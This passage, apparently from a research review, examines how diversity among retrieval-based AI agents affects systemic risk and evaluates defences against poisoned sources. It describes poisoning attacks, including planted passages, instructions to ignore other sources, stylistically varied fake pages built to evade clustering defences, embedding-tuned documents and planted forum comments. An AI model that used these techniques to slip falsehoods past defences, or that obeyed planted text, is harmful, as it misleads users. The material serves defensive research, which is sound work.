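Diversity between agents can also do harm when errors spread from one agent to another. Kobayashi (2012), in *Diversity among banks may increase systemic risk*, found that the result of Beale and colleagues reverses if one bank's failure can bring down others, so that it is again best for each bank to diversify individually. In the example with ten agents that each use a different source, at least one agent is wrong on 80% of questions even without an attack. That is tolerable if the error reaches only that agent's users, but if agents copy each other's answers, an error from any weak source can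 spread to the other agents.

Agents from different companies may also add less diversity than the same number of independent agents would. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each screened résumés with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent.

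### Who pays for diversity

A company that runs an agent has some reason to add less accurate sources to it, because using several sources helps protect its own users from an attack on any one of them. It has less reason to make its agent different from everyone else's. Suppose all agents use a source that is right 95% of the time, and one company switches its agent to a separate source that is right 85% of the time. Its users immediately get more wrong answers. Everyone else benefits, because an attack on the popular source now reaches fewer people and at least one agent can contradict the false claim.

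If attackers target only the popular source, switching benefits the operator's own users when 0.95 × (1 − q) is less than 0.85, that is, when q, the share of questions affected by attacks, is above 10.5%. The threshold for society is lower because switching also benefits other agents' users. Between the two thresholds, switching would be worthwhile overall, but no operator would do it for the sake of its own users.

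Banks have similar incentives. According to VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, a bank doesn't take into account that it raises the risk to others by becoming more like them. Managers also have a personal reason to copy their peers, since they are unlikely to lose their jobs if they all do badly together. An AI company might reason the same way. Its agent would look worse than its competitors day to day if it used a weaker source, but no worse than them if they all repeated the same falsehood.

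Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, calculates when society would want some users to accept a less accurate tool. Two models recommend fertilizer to farms, and each farm uses only one. The models have expected squared errors r₁ and r₂, with r₁ the smaller. A share ρ of each model's error is common to all its users, and λ is the weight society puts on harm from errors that add up across farms. With many farms, moving a few of them to the worse model lowers the total loss if

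λ > (r₂ − r₁) / (2ρr₁).

However, each farm prefers the better model whatever λ is. If we loosely treat r as an error rate, and the two sources are wrong 5% and 15% of the time with half of the error shared, λ has to exceed 2 before moving any users to the weaker source is worth the loss of accuracy. At λ = 4, the formula's best allocation moves only one user in eight.

Belgaid applied the model to nine kinds of machine-learning model and five Moroccan crop systems. With λ = 20, ρ = 0.25 and a limit of 10% on the average increase in error, the best allocation reduced the modeled loss by 11% to 42%. This allocation left 57% to 92% of the farms with the most accurate model. Dividing the farms equally among the three best models increased the average error by 23% to 99%. The benefits shrank when the models' errors were correlated and nearly disappeared at a correlation of 0.95.

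The values of λ and ρ were assumptions, so these percentages don't measure any real benefit. But they suggest that if diversity between agents is worthwhile, a modest amount may be enough, and that diversity helps little if the alternative sources make the same mistakes.

### How a more accurate shared tool can lower quality

In the examples so far, diversity helps mainly when something goes wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that it can also help in normal conditions. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the best remaining candidate in its own ranking. A firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is somewhat more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

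If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it would get a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates, which can be worth more than the algorithm's extra accuracy. Let U_A and U_H be the expected quality of the first firm's hire with the algorithm and with a human. Let U_AH be the quality of the second firm's hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second a human, and define U_AA and U_HH in the same way. At a certain level of accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with either method:

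U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH.

The left side is also the total quality of both hires if both firms use the algorithm. If both use humans, the total is U_H + U_HH. A less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind, so U_HH is greater than U_AH and this total is higher. If the algorithm then becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, although both would do better if neither used it.

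The result depends on three conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, a firm must be better off when its rival is less accurate. Third, the algorithm must be only slightly more accurate than the humans, because a much more accurate one improves the outcome for everyone. Some standard models of ranking errors meet the first two conditions. The Plackett-Luce model never meets the first, so under that model a shared ranking does no harm and firms should use the most accurate one.

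The loss can be small. It was about 4% in one example with two firms, and in another with three firms, average quality fell from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that in a more general setting, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one firms reach by acting in their own interest. The proof assumes that rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. It rules out losing more than half the value, but losing half would still be a lot.

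The argument applies poorly to factual questions, because a million users can all receive the same correct date for a treaty, whereas two firms can't hire the same person. It applies better when agents recommend things in short supply, such as apartments or restaurant tables.

Recommendations can also limit exploration, which Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. If all agents draw on the same reviews and always recommend the current favorite, a good restaurant with a few unlucky early reviews may never get another chance. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, groups that don't share information are together more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better of two options. They add that real platforms do experiment, and that differences in taste can produce enough variety on their own.

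### When relying on the best source is rational

Relying on one source makes the most sense when it is far better than the rest. Suppose the best source is right 99% of the time and the alternatives 70%. A majority vote of three alternatives is right only 78% of the time, so attacks would have to make the best source wrong on about 21% of questions before the vote became the better choice. A national medicines database compared with three health blogs might be such a case.

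Popular sources may also be harder to corrupt. Suppose attackers corrupt the best source, originally 95% accurate, on 1% of questions, and each of the three weaker ones, originally 85% accurate, on 5%. The best source alone is then right 94% of the time, and the majority of the three weaker ones is right 90% of the time. The extra sources make the agent less accurate and no safer, because they are much easier to attack.

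The frequency of attacks is the hardest number to find. The break-even points here run from 0.15% to 30%, and the live experiments measured how well attacks work, not how often people attempt them. The rate also varies by question. Few people would profit from false information about the boiling point of water, but a supplement seller has an obvious reason to influence what agents recommend. An agent could therefore reasonably rely on one authoritative database for a drug dose but compare several sources before recommending a product, especially if the source it uses most is a forum where anyone can post.

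## Defences that spread or check sources, and what they cost

An agent that reads several sources needs a rule for combining them. If it simply puts ten pages into the model's input, one false page can change how the model interprets the other nine, or include an instruction to ignore them. Several research teams have built systems that compare the sources before the model writes its answer. The teams tested these systems mostly on short factual questions, with small language models and about ten retrieved documents per question.

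### Answering from each document separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, the first of these systems with a mathematical guarantee. RobustRAG splits the retrieved passages into groups, by default one passage per group, and asks the model to answer the question from each group alone, so a false passage can affect only its own group's answer.

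Simple voting on these answers works badly because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". RobustRAG instead lists the keywords in each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It drops the rare keywords and has the model answer the question from the rest, without showing it the passages again.

Each answer adds at most one to a keyword's count, however often it repeats the word, so one false passage can raise any count by at most one. The team can therefore list every set of keywords an attacker could produce. If the model answers correctly from every set, the answer is *certified*, meaning that no single false passage could have made it wrong.

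The team tested RobustRAG with the model Mistral-7B on 100 questions from the RealtimeQA data set. Without an attack, RobustRAG was right 71% of the time and an ordinary RAG system 69%. The team could certify 38% of RobustRAG's answers against one false passage in ten, which is a worst-case figure, and none of the ordinary system's. When the team actually planted a false passage, RobustRAG was right 72% of the time and the ordinary system 16%.

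RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as the ordinary system. Ten separate calls don't take ten times as long, because each contains only one passage. Quality falls more for longer texts, because a list of keywords loses much of their content. The average score for short biographies fell from 78 to 65 out of 100, or to 71 with a version that combines the model's predictions word by word.

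The counting can also remove true facts. If all ten passages yield an answer, the method keeps a keyword only if it appears in at least two of the answers, so it drops a detail found on only one page, whether true or false. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, object that the method needs many passages that each answer the question alone, which a search rarely returns. Putting more passages in each group helps, but it leaves fewer groups to outvote one that gives a false answer.

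### Keeping the largest consistent set

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each document separately, but uses those answers only to decide which documents to keep. A second, smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then looks for the largest set of documents in which no two answers contradict each other, and the model writes the final answer from the full text of those documents.

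In the team's example, two of five documents are false. Documents 1, 2 and 3 are consistent with each other, and so are 1, 2 and 5. When two sets are equally large, the system keeps the one with the higher-ranked documents, in this case 1, 2 and 3. Ten documents give only 1,024 possible sets to check.

The guarantee covers attackers who corrupt at most a fifth of the k retrieved documents. If the contradiction checker makes few enough mistakes, the chance that the chosen set contains a false document shrinks exponentially as k grows. That condition is demanding. With m honest documents, the checker's rate of wrongly reporting a contradiction between two honest answers must be below 1/(2m), which is about 6% when eight of ten documents are honest. The theorem also applies only when k is large enough, and it gives no figure for ten documents, so the tests are more informative.

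Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG using GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 66.0% of questions from Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, compared with 66.6% for an ordinary system. When the top-ranked document contained instructions to give a wrong answer, the ordinary system's accuracy fell to 31% and ReliabilityRAG's to 60%. ReliabilityRAG barely reduced the quality of biographies written by the model, because the model still received whole documents.

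For longer lists of results, ReliabilityRAG draws random pairs of documents, favouring higher-ranked ones, and looks for consistency among the resulting answers. In a test with 50 documents, a false document ended up in the selected set for 0.8% of questions when it was ranked last, 12.3% when it was ranked 25th and 61.4% when it was ranked first. Shen and colleagues justify favouring high-ranked documents by arguing that top positions are hard for attackers to reach. That is true of a new page, but an attacker who targets a hub can add a comment to a page that already ranks first, without having to raise its rank.

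### Comparing documents by their meaning

Two methods from 2026 compare documents as *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. One of them, *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), measures how each document changes a separate model's internal state when that model reads it alongside the question. It subtracts the change common to all the documents, finds the middle of the results, and discards the documents far from it. The model answering the question then reads at most five of ten documents. The guarantee holds only if most of the documents are genuine and the false ones have clearly different embeddings.

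*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves eight documents and forms all 56 possible sets of three. It chooses the set that lies closest to more than half of the others and gives the model an average of that set's embeddings. This works only if most sets contain no false document. With one false document, 35 of the 56 sets are clean, but with two only 20 are, so the method can tolerate at most one false document in eight. Even then, it guarantees only a limit on how far the average can shift, and a shift within that limit can still produce a wrong answer.

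The table shows each team's results for its own method with Mistral-7B.

| Method | Questions | Right without attack, ordinary → defended | Right under attack, ordinary → defended | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | RealtimeQA | 69% → 71% | 16% → 72% | 2.8 to 3.7 times as long |
| ReliabilityRAG | RealtimeQA | 64% → 70% | 49% → 68% | 0.17 → 0.61 s |
| RAGSentinel | Natural Questions | 71% → 69% | 53% → 63% | 0.49 → 0.99 s |
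| PRA-RAG | Natural Questions | 61% → 60% | 26% → 62% | 6.0 s with PRA-RAG |

The methods can't be reliably ranked by this table, because tests of the same method gave different results. Three of these teams ran RobustRAG with Mistral-7B on Natural Questions. Compared with the ordinary system, its accuracy without an attack was 10 points lower in Shen and colleagues' test, 7 points lower in Quan and colleagues', and 6 points higher in Tan and colleagues'. Tan and colleagues also give two figures, 38% and 49%, for PRA-RAG's accuracy without an attack when run with Mistral-7B on another set of questions.

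The loss of accuracy can be much larger with a different model. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from two pages, RAGSentinel lowered accuracy without an attack from 76% to 61% and raised accuracy under attack from 43% to 60%. By the break-even calculation from the previous section, attacks would have to affect about 47% of questions before RAGSentinel improved overall accuracy. For ReliabilityRAG with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, the figure is about 2%. RAGSentinel looks better if the attacker's chosen answers are much more harmful than ordinary mistakes, since it cut the share of responses that gave those answers from 51% to 6%.

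The computation required also grows with the number of documents. A ChatGPT user's question produces about 43 addresses. For that many, ReliabilityRAG's basic method would need 43 separate answers and 903 comparisons between them, and there would be nearly nine trillion possible sets of documents, so ReliabilityRAG uses sampling for long lists.

### When one origin supplies most of the documents

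All four methods count documents, or sets of documents, and treat the majority as trustworthy. Suppose an agent retrieves ten pages, of which seven repeat one false press release and three are accurate. RobustRAG finds the false keywords in seven answers and the true ones in three. ReliabilityRAG keeps the seven as the largest consistent set and discards the other three. RAGSentinel places the centre of the documents among the seven, so it is likely to discard the accurate pages as outliers. An agent without these defences would still see the accurate pages and might mention the disagreement.

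Theorems that guarantee resistance to a limited number of false pages count each page separately, even when several repeat the same source. If an attacker corrupts one document and its claim ends up on seven pages, the theorems count seven false pages. A guarantee against two false pages in ten therefore no longer holds once three of the pages derive from the same false report.

Counting pages is a much weaker defence when many of them share an origin. Suppose each original document has an independent 10% chance of being false. If ten pages have ten different origins, six or more will be false about once in 7,000 questions. If six pages share one origin and the other four each have their own, a majority will be false whenever the shared origin is false, which is 10% of the time, or nearly 700 times as often.

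Grouping similar pages and counting each group once would help against plain copying. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that defeats such grouping. An attacker who plants several pages for one question usually words the same claim similarly on each, so a filter can group the pages and remove them together. The new attack gives each page a different style and a different supposed reason for the false answer, and limits the wording that any two pages share. One page also casts doubt on the kind of evidence that favors the right answer, without stating that answer, and then reports a later check that supports the false one.

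The team tested the attack with three language models and two collections of millions of Wikipedia passages, against an undefended system and eight defences, including RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG. The attack matched or beat earlier ones in most cases, and improved on them most against defences that look for clusters or conflicts. The attacker didn't need to see how the defence or the answering model responded.

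This result is serious for anyone who treats variety as a sign of independence, because one author wrote all the varied passages. However, it assumes that the attacker knows the exact question and can insert several passages directly into the collection. On the open web, the attacker would also have to get several pages into the same short list of search results.

### Tracing claims to separate origins

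The remedy is to count origins instead of pages. For each important claim, the agent would list the pages that support it and follow their citations back to a document that relied on no other source for the claim. Pages that led to the same document would count as one origin. In the sleeping-pill example from the start, the ten news stories would count as one origin, the press release. The agent could then require two separate origins before it called a claim established.

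The agent should keep this count next to the claim while it writes, because Jiao and colleagues found that a model can identify a claim's origin as weak and still present the claim as established.

Tracing pages to their origin takes time. If a report makes 20 important claims, each supported by three pages that are two steps from their origin, the agent has to fetch up to 120 more pages. It also has to decide how to treat pages that cite nothing. If it counts each one as a separate origin, an attacker can make copied pages look independent by leaving out the citations. Ignoring these pages would lose honest first-hand reports, including most of what people write on forums about products they own.

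Some facts have only one proper origin, such as a company's revenue or the result of a clinical trial. A strict two-origin rule would make the agent mark these as unconfirmed even when they are correct. An attacker can also invent origins, and the fake pages in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues cost about $19 each. So the agent still has to judge which origins are credible, and a well-known publisher or a public register is usually easier to judge than a new website. None of the four methods above traces origins, so their tests don't measure how much tracing would raise or lower accuracy.

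### Diversifying what the agent retrieves

A search system can also reduce repetition before the agent reads anything. The standard method is *maximal marginal relevance*, which chooses pages one at a time. Each time, it picks the page d with the highest value of

λ × (similarity of d to the question) − (1 − λ) × (greatest similarity of d to any page already chosen),

where λ is between 0 and 1, and a lower λ puts more weight on variety. Suppose λ is 0.5. A near-copy of a chosen page, with a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 to that page, scores −0.025. A less relevant but different page, with values of 0.7 and 0.3, scores 0.20 and takes the place.

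Choosing pages that differ from each other prevents ten copies of a press release from filling the results. But it can also help a false page, because a page that contradicts the others tends to differ from them. If nine accurate pages resemble each other and one false page doesn't, the method is likely to choose the false page second. An agent that reads three pages then gets a third of its material from the attacker instead of a tenth. The method also removes the repetition that RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG need to find a majority, so combining it with them could weaken those defences.

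*Hybrid retrieval* diversifies the way the system searches. It ranks documents by a mixture of two scores, one for similar meaning and one for matching words:

score = α × (similarity of meaning) + (1 − α) × (word match).

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested hybrid retrieval against an attack that plants two documents and tunes their wording until their embeddings lie close to the target question's. In 50 attempts on a collection of 67,941 posts about computer security, search by meaning alone returned both documents 38% of the time. Hybrid retrieval never returned both, whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, because the tuning had brought the documents closer to the question in meaning but hadn't given them the question's words.

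An attacker who tuned the documents for both scores got both retrieved every time. By a stricter measure than the one behind the 38% figure, the attack succeeded in 20% to 44% of attempts. This measure counts only attempts in which the documents also stayed out of the results for harmless questions. The original attack on search by meaning had succeeded only 6% of the time by the same measure. Hybrid retrieval gave no visible protection against the stronger attack, although Thornton ran that test on a much smaller sample of 2,000 posts.

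Hybrid retrieval also failed to keep the attack's two documents out of the results on a sample of Wikipedia articles, where even the original attack got both returned in all 25 attempts. Thornton didn't measure whether hybrid retrieval makes ordinary search results better or worse.

Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two other changes to retrieval. RAGPart splits each document into fragments and averages their embeddings, so that a tampered fragment has less influence on the document's embedding. RAGMask hides short stretches of a document one at a time, and removes a stretch if the document's similarity to the question falls sharply without it. Both need less computation than extra calls to a large language model, because the models that compute embeddings are much smaller.

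All these changes target documents that get into the results only through tampering. They would do little against a false comment in a popular and relevant forum thread, because the comment doesn't need to raise the thread's ranking. An agent's developer also can't change how an outside company's search index ranks pages.

### Blocking and screening

The simplest defence against false comments is to stop reading sites where anyone can post. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* tested this with the research agent Co-STORM by blocking eight such domains for all 176 questions. The agent retrieved fewer pages per question, 10.2 instead of 12.5, because it didn't search more to replace the blocked ones. Another language model rated the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average rating fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

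The Cornell team warns that blocking may harm reports more than the rating suggests. The rating mostly reflects how well the language model writes, and a model can write a well-organized report from poor material. For example, a report on how hard it is to cancel a cable contract, based on the company's own help pages, could be clear and thorough but leave out the hour on hold that customers describe on Reddit. The measure of source variety, which fell from 0.604 to 0.585, also misses much of what makes first-hand accounts different.

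The same paper concludes that blocking makes the reports worse. That is plausible, but a drop of 0.04 points is weak evidence for it, and the test didn't measure the reports' accuracy or usefulness to readers. Blocking also misses hacked professional sites and any site that isn't on the list.

An agent could instead ask a language model to check each retrieved text for signs of manipulation. The team calculated that checking everything would add between 33% and 61% to the number of model calls, depending on the agent, while checking only user-written pages would add 7% to 11%. Concentration keeps the second figure low, because the riskiest material comes from a small part of the results. The paper doesn't report how many planted comments such a check would catch. A small purpose-built classifier would need less computing power, but nobody has collected the examples of planted and genuine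 comments it would need. It might also discard honest advice because the advice names a brand.

Automatic tests of writing style failed to catch the planted comments. A common filter measures *perplexity*, or how poorly a language model predicts a text, because some attacks insert strings of odd words. The planted comments had slightly lower perplexity than ordinary forum posts, so filtering out high-perplexity text would have removed more genuine posts than false ones.

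Checking the finished report didn't help either. Reports containing the attacker's recommendation were more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on different questions were to each other. This comparison favours the attacker, since reports on different questions are bound to differ. But it shows that a planted recommendation changes so little of the text that the report as a whole still looks normal.

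### Guarding the sources that agents use most

If many answers rely on a few pages, checking those pages also costs little per answer. Suppose, for illustration, that it costs $10 a day to have someone check a page for false additions. That is a tenth of a cent per answer for a page that agents use in 10,000 answers a day, but a dollar per answer for a page they use in only ten.

In the Cornell simulation, which covered 11 topics, one altered page per topic was enough to reach most of an agent's reports. A defender watching those 11 pages would have seen all of these attacks. The company that runs an agent has an advantage over an attacker because it has logs of what the agent retrieves, while the attacker has to guess from their own searches.

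An agent's operator could save copies of the most retrieved pages and have the agent ignore anything added in the last few days, to give moderators time to remove false comments. If moderators removed 80% of false comments within two days, a two-day delay would keep the agent from seeing those comments. The delay matters because agents can keep using a comment after a moderator deletes it, as several services did with deleted articles in the live experiments by Liu and colleagues. However, the agent would miss recent information, which is often what it was searching for.

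The 80% is another invented number, and the benefit depends almost entirely on it. Nobody has measured the real figure, but *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* predicts that attackers will have to repost often in heavily moderated communities and that their posts will last longer on small forums. It also cites a study of Reddit by Corsi and colleagues, who found that members moderated much more in highly organized communities, while other communities consistently voted for content from unreliable sources. Reddit's average removal time would therefore be a poor guide to any particular thread. Removal times vary on Wikipedia too, where the fake articles about Russian history survived in the Chinese edition for over a decade.

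The operator of a search index can also watch for unusual retrieval patterns. Thornton calculated the share of each document's retrievals that came from sensitive questions. A planted document should have a high share, because its author wants it to appear for the target question and stay hidden otherwise. At about seven to ten alerts a day, this method caught 67% of planted documents among Wikipedia articles but only 17% among the security posts, where many legitimate documents also cover sensitive subjects. A false comment on a popular thread would probably go undetected, because the thread's retrieval pattern would hardly change.

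Guarding popular pages doesn't help with questions that only one or two obscure pages answer. There are far too many obscure pages to watch, and attackers may turn to them if the popular pages are well protected. When an answer rests on a single page, the agent could tell the user so. This warning takes almost no extra work, and it would have applied to most of the invented claims in the data-void experiment.

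### Tests of one system at a time

The tests in this section measure how often a single system goes wrong, not how many agents would go wrong together. If a defence reduces an attack's success rate to 10%, one agent in ten might repeat the falsehood on every targeted question, or all the agents might repeat it on one targeted question in ten. Asking a few more agents would expose the falsehood only in the first case.

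If many companies adopted the same defence, the second outcome could become more likely. ReliabilityRAG's basic method applies a fixed rule to its documents, so agents that receive the same search results and judge them alike will keep the same documents. If the highest-ranked page is false and the rule keeps it for one of these agents, the rule will keep it for all of them. The defence could still be worthwhile because it would make such failures rarer, but the remaining ones would be harder to notice.

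The research teams could check this with data they already have. Shen and colleagues, for example, ran five methods with three language models on the same questions and the same false documents. They would only have to count how often two systems gave the same false answer and compare that with the number expected if the systems failed independently.
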